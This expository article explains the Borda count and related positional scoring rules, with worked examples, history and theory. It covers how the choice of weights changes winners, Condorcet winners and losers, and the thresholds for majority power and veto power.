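# The Borda count and its variants: how scoring weights choose between consensus and majority

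## How does a scoring rule turn rankings into a winner?

The Borda count is a voting method in which every voter ranks the candidates, each place on a ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French naval officer and mathematician who proposed it to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. Sports juries use versions of it to pick award winners, and Slovenia uses it to fill two seats in its National Assembly. The Pacific island state of Nauru has elected its parliament since 1971 under a close variant, the Dowdall rule.

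The Borda count gives points for places below first, and most praise and criticism of the method stem from this. A candidate whom few voters love and few dislike can collect more points than one whom a large bloc puts first. How much the method favors such a candidate depends on how many points the lower places earn.

### Ballots, weights and totals

A ballot, for now, is one voter's complete ranking of the m candidates, without ties. The ballots of all n voters together make up the profile. A positional scoring rule attaches a number of points to each place, and the list of these numbers is its weight vector, (w1, w2, ..., wm). The weights may stay level from one place to the next but never rise on the way down, and w1 must exceed wm, since otherwise every election would end in a tie. If p1 voters put a candidate first, p2 put the same candidate second, and so on, the candidate's total score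 is

w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wm·pm.

The highest total wins, and the totals also put the whole field in order. These are the weight vectors of the main rules when four candidates stand:

| Rule | Weights, first place to last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | The candidate with the most first places wins |
| Anti-plurality | 1, 1, 1, 0 | The candidate with the fewest last places wins |
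| Borda count | 3, 2, 1, 0 | The highest total wins |
| Dowdall rule | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | The highest total wins |
| k-Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | The k highest totals win the k seats |

Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, worked an example with 21 voters and three candidates:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

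With three candidates, the Borda weights are 2, 1 and 0. Candidate A has 8 first places and no second places, which makes 16 points. B has 7 firsts and 7 seconds, which makes 14 + 7 = 21. C has 6 firsts and 14 seconds, which makes 12 + 14 = 26. C wins and A comes last. A plurality vote on the same ballots reverses the order, with 8 votes for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. Borda explained A's plurality win by saying that B and C split the 13 voters who preferred either of them to A. He compared the pair to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

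Borda's own totals were 37, 42 and 47, because he gave 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a last. Each total is 21 higher than the one above, one extra point for each ballot. The two scales are the same rule. More generally, replacing every weight w by αw + β, where α is positive and β is any number, never changes the order of the candidates. Each candidate appears once on each of the n ballots, so a total of S becomes αS + βn. The βn is the same for every candidate, and multiplying by a positive α keeps the totals in the same order. Borda made the same point when he wrote that if last place is worth a, the next a + b, and the next a + 2b, then a and b "can be any that one will wish". He should have added that b must be positive, since a negative b would elect the least popular candidate. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, likewise describes the scale from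 m down to 1 and the scale from m − 1 down to 0 as two formulations of one method.

The same rescaling makes it easier to compare different-looking rules. Subtracting 1/4 from each of the four Dowdall weights and multiplying the results by 4 gives 3, 1, 1/3 and 0. The Borda weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so second place is worth half as much under Dowdall as under Borda, and third place a third as much. Changing the relative size of the steps between weights can change the winner. The equivalence also depends on complete ballots, because the constant isn't added to the score of a candidate left off a ballot.

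### Scores as one-to-one comparisons

A Borda score can also be calculated by comparing candidates in pairs, and much of the theory relies on this method. On a single ballot, the candidate in place j earns m − j points and has m − j candidates below, so each point corresponds to one rival whom the voter ranks lower. Across all ballots, the Borda score of x is therefore the number of times voters place x above another candidate. If N(x, y) is the number of voters who place x above y, the score is the sum of N(x, y) over every other candidate y.

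Borda proved this for three candidates by imagining separate two-way elections between each pair. A voter who ranks a candidate first would vote for that candidate in both of the elections in which the candidate stands, a voter who ranks the candidate second would do so in one, and a voter who ranks the candidate last in neither. For his 21 ballots the table of comparisons looks like this:

| | Above A | Above B | Above C | Row total |
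|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 13 | – | 8 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 13 | – | 26 |

The row totals are the Borda scores on the scale that gives last place zero points. Borda thought holding the separate elections was impractical, since m candidates make m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 3 pairs for three candidates but 45 for ten. Rankings give the same figures in one round of voting. Stefansson (1991), in *Borda's method applied*, observes that chess tournaments also use the pairwise version to find their best player. Every player meets every other, and each player's points from all the games are added up.

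A voter who ranks a candidate in place r among m candidates gives that candidate m − r points. Over n voters, a candidate's score is therefore n times (m minus the candidate's average place), so the candidate with the highest Borda score also has the best average place. In Borda's example, the average place is 3 − 26/21, or about 1.76, for C, exactly 2 for B, and about 2.24 for A.

The comparison table is enough to work out the Borda result but not the plurality result. If two voters rank the candidates ABC and CBA, every pairwise contest ends 1–1 and every candidate has a Borda score of 2. The same is true if they rank them BAC and CAB. But B has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so the same table can come from ballots with different plurality results.

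### Majorities and cycles

The table also shows who would win each contest, which suggests a different idea of who deserves to win. A majority favourite is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons, and a Condorcet loser loses all of them. These last two terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a mathematician and Borda's colleague at the Academy. Every majority favourite is a Condorcet winner, since the same majority carries each contest, but a Condorcet winner need not be a majority favourite. In Borda's example, no candidate has the 11 first places needed for a majority of the 21 voters, yet C is the Condorcet winner, beating both rivals by 13 to 8, while A loses both contests by the same margin. Borda wanted only the sum of the votes, and Barnett points out in *The French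 Connection*, a history of the two men's work on voting, that Borda never remarked on C's double victory.

Each pairwise contest splits n votes between two candidates, so the average Borda score across the whole field is always n(m − 1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so it must finish below that average and can never win a Borda count. A Condorcet winner must finish above the average, but not necessarily first. Condorcet objected in 1785 that Borda's method could pass over such a candidate.

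Majority comparisons have a difficulty of their own, because a Condorcet winner may not exist. Three voters are enough to show it:

- the first ranks A, then B, then C;
- the second ranks B, then C, then A;
- the third ranks C, then A, then B.

Two of the three voters place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle. Whichever candidate is chosen, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

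Reilly counts it as an advantage of the Borda count that it always gives a definite result, whereas majority comparisons may form a cycle. Point totals cannot form a cycle, but they can tie, as in the three-voter example, where each candidate has 3 points. In cycles with more voters, the totals usually differ. Barnett quotes Condorcet's first example, which has 60 voters: 23 rank the candidates ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Adding each candidate's votes across its two contests gives Borda scores of 58 for A, 69 for B and 53 for C. B wins because it beats C by a wide margin and loses to A by a narrow one. The Borda count uses the size of each majority, which a list of who beat whom leaves out.

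### Where the method came from

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and lawyer, described the same arithmetic as Borda some 350 years earlier in *The Catholic Concordance*, written in 1433–34 at the Council of Basel. *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto, 2008) includes a translation and study of the passage by Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim. Nicholas wanted a cleaner way for the seven prince electors to choose the German king. If there were ten candidates, each elector would receive ten slips, each with one name and the numbers 1 to 10. He would mark 1 for the least suitable candidate and work up to 10 for the best, then put the slips into a sack. A priest would read them out, a teller would add the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total would become king. Nicholas recommended identical pens and ink so that nobody could recognise a vote.

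Nicholas then added a precaution that could change the winner. An elector who was himself a candidate would not receive the slip with his own name. Hägele and Pukelsheim imagine that all seven electors rank the same elector first among the ten candidates and agree on who comes second. The best man gets 10 points from each of his six colleagues, for a total of 60, while the second-best gets 9 from all seven electors and wins with 63. Hägele and Pukelsheim also defend Nicholas's originality. He owned a copy of an electoral tract by the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull, but Llull's procedure was a knockout series of one-to-one votes, and uncorrected copying errors suggest that Nicholas had not followed the tract closely. The errors are indirect evidence, but the two procedures clearly differ.

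Many later accounts, including Reilly's, date Borda's paper to 1770, but documents support only 1784. The earlier date comes from a note published with the paper, in which Borda says he first presented the ideas on 16 June 1770. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, checked the Academy's minutes. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet told the Academy that he meant to publish a book on the mathematics of voting, and on 21 July Borda read his paper, apparently to claim priority. Condorcet edited the Academy's proceedings and added the paper to the volume then in press, which was the one for 1781 and came out in 1784. No historian has found any trace of a 1770 paper in the archives, but Brian thinks Borda likely talked about academic elections around that time, so his claim may have some basis.

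The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the debate over the right winner to an argument between Borda and Condorcet. The two men did disagree, but Brian found no evidence that they ever discussed their disagreement directly.

After the Revolution the Academy became part of a new National Institute, which elected members by Borda's method. The sources disagree about how long this lasted. According to Barnett, the Institute adopted the method in 1795 on the advice of the statesman Pierre Daunou. Napoleon, who had been elected under the system, asked for a review in March 1800, and Daunou responded in 1801 with a hostile report, published in 1803. Stefansson writes that the Academy used the method from 1796 until 1803, when Napoleon had it abolished. A biographical page, *Jean-Charles de Borda*, cites Jean Mascart's 1919 life of Borda for adoption around year VI of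 the Republican calendar (1797–98) and abandonment by year VIII (1799–1800). Some of these end dates may mark different stages in the method's abandonment, since Napoleon requested the review in year VIII and Daunou's report was published in 1803. Barnett adds that the Institute kept the method for some elections after the report, so "abolished" is probably too strong.

By the 1950s hardly anyone remembered the method or the quarrel around it. Reilly credits the revival to the economist Duncan Black, whose *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958) recovered much of the eighteenth-century work. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book had founded the modern theory of collective choice, praised Black's history in his second edition and, according to Barnett, admitted a "certain want of diligence" in looking for his predecessors. The new readers were mostly theorists with little interest in actual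 elections. Nauru had been using its variant for three decades when Reilly wrote about the country in 2002, but as far as Reilly could tell, the specialists had never heard of that variant.

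## How can the same ballots elect different winners under different weights?

With three candidates, choosing a scoring rule comes down to choosing one number, the value of a second place. Since rescaling the weights leaves the result unchanged, any weight vector (w1, w2, w3) has an equivalent version in which a first place earns 1 point and a last place 0. The second place then earns

s = (w2 − w3) / (w1 − w3),

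which lies between 0 and 1. This is the rule's middle weight.

Weights are easier to compare when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Subtracting 1/3 from each of the Dowdall weights (1, 1/2, 1/3) gives (2/3, 1/6, 0), and multiplying by 3/2 gives (1, 1/4, 0). Second place therefore earns half a point under the original weights but is only a quarter of the way from last place to first. Halving the Borda weights (2, 1, 0) gives (1, 1/2, 0), which puts second place halfway.

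| Rule | Usual weights | Middle weight s |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| Anti-plurality | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The conversion preserves the result only because the candidate with the highest total wins. *Optimal Voting* (2026) also considers lotteries in which a candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its score. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change those chances, but adding a positive constant to every weight brings them closer together.

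### One hundred ballots, three winners

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A | B | C |
| 28 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | B | A |

A has 40 first places and 10 second places, B has 35 and 32, and C has 25 and 58. With weights (1, s, 0), the scores are

- A: 40 + 10s
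- B: 35 + 32s
- C: 25 + 58s

and the four rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (s = 0) | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
| Dowdall (s = 1/4) | 42.5 | 43 | 39.5 | B |
| Borda (s = 1/2) | 45 | 51 | 54 | C |
| Anti-plurality (s = 1) | 50 | 67 | 83 | C |

With the usual weights, the Dowdall totals are 61.67 for A, 62 for B and 59.67 for C, and the Borda totals are 90, 102 and 108. B wins under Dowdall by only a third of a point.

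Each candidate's score is their number of first places plus s times their number of second places. B ties with A when 40 + 10s = 35 + 32s, which gives s = 5/22, or about 0.227. C ties with B when 35 + 32s = 25 + 58s, which gives s = 10/26, or about 0.385. A wins below the first value, C wins above the second, and B wins in between. The Dowdall rule, at s = 0.25, is just above the first value. C also overtakes A at s = 15/48, or about 0.313, but B is ahead of both there, so this changes only who comes second.

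In one-to-one contests, C beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 53 to 47, and B beats A by 55 to 45. C is therefore the Condorcet winner and A is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects A on these ballots and Borda elects C, although Borda doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner.

Pairing off voters with opposite rankings helps explain the disagreement. The example contains 12 pairs of ABC with CBA, 28 pairs of ACB with BCA, and 5 pairs of BAC with CAB. Of the ten voters left over, eight vote CBA and two vote BCA. Each pair gives 1 point to each of the two candidates at the ends and 2s points to the one in the middle. These amounts are equal only when s = 1/2, which is the Borda count. The 90 paired voters then give every candidate the same total, and the other ten decide the election for C. When s is below 1/2, each pair gives more points to the candidates at the ends, and A is at an end in 40 of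 the 45 pairs. When s is above 1/2, the candidate in the middle gets more, and that candidate is C in 28 of the pairs.

The mathematician Donald Saari generalises this point in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999). He splits a three-candidate profile into separate components and traces every difference between scoring rules to one of them, which stays the same when all voters reverse their rankings. He also uses this result to argue for the Borda count.

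### Does a weight closer to Borda's give a safer result?

Electing a Condorcet loser, as plurality does in the example, becomes rarer as s approaches 1/2. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, reproduce figures that Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated in 2000 for 101 voters. They give the probability that each rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one:

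| Middle weight s | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Moving s towards 1/2 helps on average, but it can still hurt on some ballots unless it reaches 1/2. Doi and Nakamura prove that for any scoring rule other than Borda, however close to it, and any second rule, some profile makes the first rule elect a Condorcet loser while the second does not. Borda is therefore the only scoring rule that can avoid Condorcet losers more often than another rule without doing worse on some other ballots.

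A weight near Borda's can do worse than plurality by electing a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest. Suppose that, of 200 voters, 3 rank the candidates ABC, 77 ACB, 19 BAC, 65 BCA, 19 CAB and 17 CBA. A loses to both B and C by 101 to 99, which makes A the Condorcet loser. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place earns s, the scores are 80 + 38s for A, 84 + 20s for B and 36 + 142s for C. Plurality (s = 0) elects B. At s = 0.4, A wins with 95.2 points to 92 for B and 92.8 for C. A wins whenever s is between 2/9 and 11/26, a range that includes the Dowdall rule at 1/4. C wins above that range, including under Borda at s = 1/2, so a rule between plurality and Borda can elect a candidate whom neither would elect.

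### When the weights cannot matter

Some comparisons between candidates come out the same way whatever the weights. With m candidates, A scores at least as high as B under every weight vector exactly when, for each j from 1 to m − 1, at least as many voters rank A in their top j as rank B there.

The proof treats each weight as a sum of steps. Under the weights (3, 2, 1, 0), for example, a second place is worth the step from second to third plus the step from third to fourth. In general, a candidate in place r on a ballot earns

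wr = (wr − wr+1) + (wr+1 − wr+2) + ... + (wm−1 − wm) + wm.

The step between places j and j + 1 goes to a candidate once for every voter who has that candidate in place j or higher. If Tj(A) is the number of voters who place A in their top j, A's total over all n ballots is therefore

(w1 − w2)·T1(A) + (w2 − w3)·T2(A) + ... + (wm−1 − wm)·Tm−1(A) + n·wm.

B's total has the same form and the same final term, n·wm. Subtracting B's total from A's therefore leaves a sum in which each step is multiplied by the difference Tj(A) − Tj(B). No step is negative, because weights never rise from a higher rank to a lower one. If none of the differences is negative either, A's total is at least as large as B's.

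The condition is also necessary. Suppose that, for some j, more voters rank B in their top j places than rank A there. If each of the first j places earns 1 point and the rest earn 0, each candidate's total is the number of voters who rank it in their top j, so B beats A. B still beats A if the weights are adjusted so that each place earns slightly more than the next, because B leads by at least one point and small enough changes to the weights cannot close that gap.

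With three candidates, only two counts need checking. The plurality score counts first places, and the anti-plurality score counts first and second places together. A candidate who leads a rival on both also leads for every s in between. In the 100-voter example, A, B and C have plurality scores of 40, 35 and 25, and anti-plurality scores of 50, 67 and 83. The second ranking reverses the first, so each pair of candidates switches order at some value of s.

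In Borda's own example of 21 voters, ranking the candidates by first places also gives the reverse of ranking them by top-two places. A, B and C have 8, 7 and 6 first places, but 8, 14 and 20 top-two places. Their score lines happen to meet at one point, s = 1/7, where every candidate scores 8. The order is A, B, C below 1/7 and C, B, A above it, so B never wins outright. Dowdall weights would have given the same result as Borda's.

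Doi and Nakamura print a different version of that example, in which all eight of A's supporters rank B second. In Borda's original, only one of them did, and the other seven ranked C second. The plurality scores are unchanged, but B's top-two count rises to 21 and C's falls to 13. B now leads C in both first-place votes (7 to 6) and top-two count (21 to 13), so no weights can put C ahead of B. The weights still affect the order of A and B, which reverses at s = 1/14.

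The test does not use majority contests, and a candidate can win all of them yet lose under every choice of weights. In an example of Saari's with 114 voters, 33 rank the candidates ABC, 25 BAC, 14 BCA, 25 CAB and 17 CBA. A beats each rival by 58 to 56. But A has 33 first places to B's 39, and each has 50 second places, so their lines are parallel and B scores 6 points more than A for every s. C wins under plurality and for any s below 1/12, and B wins for any s above it.

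### More candidates, more free weights

With first place fixed at 1 and last place at 0, four candidates leave two weights to choose, and m candidates leave m − 2. One number is then no longer enough to describe a rule. Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019), in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, give an example with 38 voters and four candidates, whom the table calls D, E, F and G:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
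|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | E | F | G | D |
| 5 | D | F | E | G |
| 10 | G | F | E | D |
| 8 | E | F | D | G |
| 7 | G | D | F | E |

Nobody puts F first, but 31 of the 38 voters put F second. The top-j counts are enough to calculate the result under any scoring rule:

| Candidate | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 12 | 20 | 37 |
| E | 16 | 16 | 31 | 63 |
| F | 0 | 31 | 38 | 69 |
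| G | 17 | 17 | 25 | 59 |

The first column is the plurality result, which puts G first and F last. Borda's steps all equal 1, so a candidate's Borda score is the sum of its top-j counts, shown in the last column. F moves from last place under plurality to first under Borda. D can never win, because E and G are ahead of it in every column.

Neither E nor G has any second places, so the contest between them depends only on the third weight. E has 16 firsts and 15 thirds, and G has 17 firsts and 8 thirds. If a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, E beats G when a third place is worth more than 1/7. A third place under Dowdall is worth only 1/9 on this scale, so G beats E, by 22.92 points to 22.75 with the usual Dowdall weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. F needs a high second weight to win.

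E can win if the third weight is high enough for E to beat G and the second weight is low enough for E to beat F. Anderson and colleagues find such a rule by trying different sizes for the three steps between consecutive weights. Steps of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 produce weights of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which give E 19 points, G 18.6, F 13.8 and D 9.4.

The search works because the possible results have a simple shape. When the steps are scaled to add up to 1, each candidate's total is a weighted average of its top-j counts, so every scoring rule is a mixture of "vote-for-j" rules. With four candidates, the possible results fill a triangle whose corners are the results of voting for one, two and three candidates. Anderson and colleagues point out that a dishonest official who already had the ballots could try random mixtures, list the resulting rankings and announce the weights that produced the one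 they preferred. This is a good reason to fix the weights before anyone votes.

### How many rankings can one profile produce?

Saari represents every possible result for three candidates as a position in an equilateral triangle with one candidate at each corner. The candidates' shares of the total score determine the position, and the closer it is to a corner, the better that candidate has done. Three lines through the center mark the ties between pairs of candidates and divide the triangle into six regions, one for each strict ranking.

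As s goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along a straight segment, which Saari calls the procedure line. For the 100 voters above, the line runs from the plurality shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent for A, B and C to the anti-plurality shares of 25, 33.5 and 41.5 percent. The Borda result is two thirds of the way along the line for every profile, which here gives 30, 34 and 36 percent.

A straight line that doesn't run along a tie line can cross each of the three tie lines at most once. It therefore passes through at most four regions, so a three-candidate profile can produce at most four strict rankings. The 100-voter example produces four: ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. The other two, ACB and CAB, put B last, which can't happen on these ballots because B's score is always above the average of A's and C's. Twice B's score minus the scores of A and C is 5 − 4s, which is positive for every s up to 1.

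Eleven voters are enough to produce the same variety. In an example from *Mathematics and Voting* (Saari, 2008), 3 voters rank the candidates ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA and 4 CBA. Plurality elects A, Borda elects C and anti-plurality elects B. As s varies, seven different rankings appear, four strict and three with a tie. The Dowdall rule (s = 1/4) produces one of the ties, with A and C on 5 points each.

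Saari (1991), in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, developed a geometric theory of how many rankings one profile can produce. Saari (2008) gives the maximum for m candidates as (m − 1)·(m − 1)! strict rankings, where (m − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m − 1. This equals m! − (m − 1)!, or all the strict rankings except one in every m. The maximum is 4 out of 6 for three candidates, 18 out of 24 for four, and 3,265,920 out of 3,628,800 for ten. For each m, every whole number of strict rankings from 1 up to the maximum occurs for some profile.

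Anderson and colleagues prove the limit with the same decomposition into steps that settles the comparison of two candidates. Their argument has three parts.

1. All the results of one profile lie on one side of a flat boundary. In practical terms, one can attach a number to each candidate, with the numbers adding up to zero but not all zero, so that multiplying each candidate's total by its number and adding the products never gives a negative result. In the 100-voter example, −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C will do.

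2. Take a strict ranking and add up the attached numbers from the top down. If the running sum never rises above zero, the ranking cannot occur. The sum of products equals the gap between first and second place times the first running sum, plus the gap between second and third place times the next running sum, and so on. The gaps are all positive and at least one running sum is negative, so the whole would be negative, which the boundary rules out. For the ranking ACB the running sums are −1 and −2 before the final zero.

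3. Seat the candidates around a table. There are (m − 1)! different seatings. In each of them, start counting just after the point where the running sum was highest, and from there it never rises above zero. Every seating therefore gives at least one impossible ranking, and different seatings give different ones.

At least (m − 1)! rankings therefore cannot occur under any weights. Anderson and colleagues also construct profiles on which all the other rankings can occur. In these profiles, the only impossible rankings are those that put one particular candidate last, just as B can never come last in the 100-voter example.

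Saari published two different figures for how many rankings a single ten-candidate profile can generate. In 1999 he wrote that it was over 84 million, and in 2008 he gave "over three million", which matches the formula. The larger figure must include rankings with ties, because only 3,628,800 strict rankings of ten candidates exist. With ties allowed, there are 102,247,563 possible rankings.

Saari adds that with four or more candidates, some profiles let every candidate finish in every place, depending on the weights. This can't happen with three candidates, because the missing rankings always include two that are neighbors in the triangle and share either a first-placed or a last-placed candidate. For the 16 candidates in the French presidential election of 2002, the upper limit is over 19 trillion strict rankings, and Saari suspects that 40 or 50 voters might be enough to produce trillions.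 These limits don't show how often the rules disagree in real elections. If all the voters submit the same ballot, no weights can reverse the order of any two candidates.

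## Why can the Borda count reject a majority's first choice?

Suppose that 55 of 100 voters rank three candidates ABC and the other 45 rank them BCA. A is the majority favourite and beats each rival by 55 to 45. The Borda scores are 110 for A, 145 for B and 45 for C, so B wins.

An ABC ballot puts A one point ahead of B, and a BCA ballot puts B two points ahead of A. The majority's 55 ballots give A a lead of 55 points and the minority's 45 give B a lead of 90, so B wins by 35. C has no chance of winning but still affects the result, because the minority ranks C between B and A while the majority ranks C below both. If C withdrew, each ballot would give one point to the candidate it ranks higher, and A would win by 55 to 45.

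A also loses under many other weights. With weights (1, s, 0), A has 55 points and B has 45 + 55s, so B wins whenever s is above 2/11, or about 0.18. The Dowdall rule, which corresponds to s = 1/4, elects B by 58.75 to 55.

### How large a majority is safe?

Let p be the share of voters who rank A first. The worst case for A is that all of these voters put the same rival, B, second, while everyone else puts B first and A last. No other arrangement gives A fewer points or any rival more. A's supporters then give A a lead of p(w1 − w2) points per voter in the electorate, and the rest give B a lead of (1 − p)(w1 − wm). A wins if the first lead is larger, which means that

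p > (w1 − wm) / ((w1 − w2) + (w1 − wm)).

Above this share, A wins whatever else is on the ballots. At or below it, the result depends on the lower places.

| Rule | Threshold | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Dowdall | 2(m − 1)/(3m − 2) | 57.1% | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| Borda | (m − 1)/m | 66.7% | 80% | 90% |

The Borda threshold rises with the number of candidates because the minority can rank each added candidate between B and A, while A's supporters may still rank B second, which puts A only one point ahead on their ballots. Under Dowdall, a first place is worth half a point more than a second and less than one point more than a last. B's lead on each minority ballot is therefore less than twice A's lead on each majority ballot, and the threshold stays below two thirds. A scoring rule's threshold equals one half only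 when second and last place carry the same weight (w2 = wm), so plurality is the only scoring rule that never rejects a majority favourite.

Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, calculated this threshold while looking for ways to protect minorities. The common method is to require a larger majority, but they point out that this favors one option, usually the status quo. A scoring rule can make a bare majority less decisive without treating any option as the default.

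Borda had already derived (m − 1)/m for his own method while working out how many votes would guarantee that a plurality winner also won under a full ranking. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, the winner needs every vote. Borda remarked that this would justify a northern nation's custom of electing its king unanimously. According to the Academy's summary of his paper, the nation was Poland, where any noble could become king, but it was doubtful that the lawmakers had this reasoning in mind.

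His calculation also gives a less demanding test when the runner-up's number of first places, z, is known. A is then safe with more than (z + (m − 2)n)/(m − 1) first places. With 100 voters, three candidates and a runner-up with 20 first places, A needs 61 instead of 67.

In real elections, a majority's first choice usually wins even when the majority is below the threshold. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections with five variants of the Borda count. Under each variant, a majority favourite lost in at most 3 of 228 cases. Most of the original elections used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes that candidate's ballots to their next choice.

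One of the exceptions was the 2022 race for Alaska's House District 6. Sarah Vance, a Republican, won it with 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes, or 52 percent. More than 90 percent of the voters who preferred one of her two independent opponents ranked her last or left her off the ballot. One of those opponents, Louis Flora, wins under two of the five Borda variants.

One of the two variants divides a ballot's unused points equally among the candidates it leaves unranked. Under this rule, on a scale of 2, 1 and 0, Flora gets 11,352 points and Vance 11,259.5. Vance's supporters give her an average of 1.46 more points per ballot than Flora, while Flora's supporters give Flora 1.71 more than Vance. Across all their ballots, these margins almost cancel out, and the 351 supporters of the third candidate, Ginger Bryant, decide the result for Flora. The voters filled in their ballots for an instant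 runoff, so they might have ranked the candidates differently in a Borda election.

### Last places and the average score

Under Borda, a majority has more power to block a candidate than to elect one. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank last is a Condorcet loser, meaning they lose every head-to-head contest, so they score below the average and cannot win.

A Condorcet winner always scores above the average, but possibly only just. Lumen Learning's *Voting Theory* has an example in which 100 people choose a city for a conference:

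| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Seattle | Tacoma | Olympia | Puyallup |
| 25 | Tacoma | Puyallup | Olympia | Seattle |
| 10 | Puyallup | Tacoma | Olympia | Seattle |
| 14 | Olympia | Tacoma | Puyallup | Seattle |

The average score is 150. Seattle, the majority favourite, gets 153, and Tacoma, which is first or second on every ballot, gets 225.

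The mathematician E. J. Nanson used the average Borda score to build a method that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In *Cases of More than Three Candidates*, part of his 1882 paper on elections, he proposed removing every candidate at or below the average, recounting the ballots for the rest and repeating until one candidate remains. A Condorcet winner is above the average in every round, so is never removed. In the example with 55 and 45 voters, the average is 100, so C drops out with 45 points and A then beats B.

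Nanson also noticed that a candidate with a high enough Borda score must have a majority of first places. A candidate without a majority is ranked second or lower on at least half the ballots, so their average place is 1.5 at best. Anyone with a better average must therefore be the majority favourite, and they win the Borda count because no rival can match that average. Borda can reject a majority favourite only when nobody's average place is better than 1.5.

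With three candidates, a rule that makes it easier for a majority to elect its favourite makes it harder for a majority to keep a candidate from winning. Suppose a share v of the voters rank A last. A does best if everyone else ranks A first and B and C split the remaining points equally. With weights (1, s, 0), A then averages 1 − v points per voter and each rival averages (s + v)/2, so A is certain to lose once v exceeds (2 − s)/3. By the earlier formula, A is certain to win once its share of first places exceeds 1/(2 − s). Raising s therefore lowers the share needed to defeat A and raises the share needed to elect A.

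| Rule | Middle weight s | A must win if first on more than | A must lose if last on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Dowdall | 1/4 | 4/7 | 7/12 |
| Borda | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

With three candidates, the threshold for a group of voters to elect its first choice and the threshold for it to exclude its last choice always multiply to 1/3. If both were one half, their product would be 1/4, so no scoring rule can let a bare majority do both. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) cites proofs by Sanver and Woeginger that the conflict also exists with more than three candidates.

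### Majority power and veto power

Voters may agree on a party or political direction without agreeing on one candidate. Kondratev and Nesterov extend the threshold to cover such groups. Suppose that everyone in a group ranks the same f candidates in the top f places, in any order. A rule has more majority power when the share of voters that the group must exceed to guarantee that one of these candidates wins is lower. Veto power works the same way for a group that ranks the same d candidates in the bottom d places and wants none of them elected. These thresholds assume that the group's members don't coordinate how they order the candidates they like or dislike.

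Under Borda with m candidates, a group with f shared favourites needs more than (2m − f − 1)/(2m) of the voters to guarantee that one of them wins. In the worst case, the favourites receive equal total scores and the group ranks the strongest outsider right after them. The favourites then lead the outsider by an average of (f + 1)/2 points on each of the group's ballots. The other voters rank the outsider first and the favourites last, so the favourites trail by an average of (2m − f − 1)/2 points on each of those ballots. These two margins add up to m, so the favourites and the outsider tie when the group's share of the voters is (2m − f − 1)/2 divided by m. With a single favourite (f = 1), the threshold is again (m − 1)/m.

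Blocking d candidates is the same as electing one of the other m − d, so Borda's veto quota is (m + d − 1)/(2m). For one disliked candidate, this is one half. If the number of candidates isn't fixed, the group needs more than d/(d + 1) to be sure of blocking d of them. This worst case occurs when the group dislikes all but one candidate and so is trying to elect a single favourite.

With ten candidates, a group must exceed these shares:

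| The group's aim | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elect its one favourite | 50% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Elect one of three favourites | 75% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Elect one of five favourites | 83.3% | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Block one candidate | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
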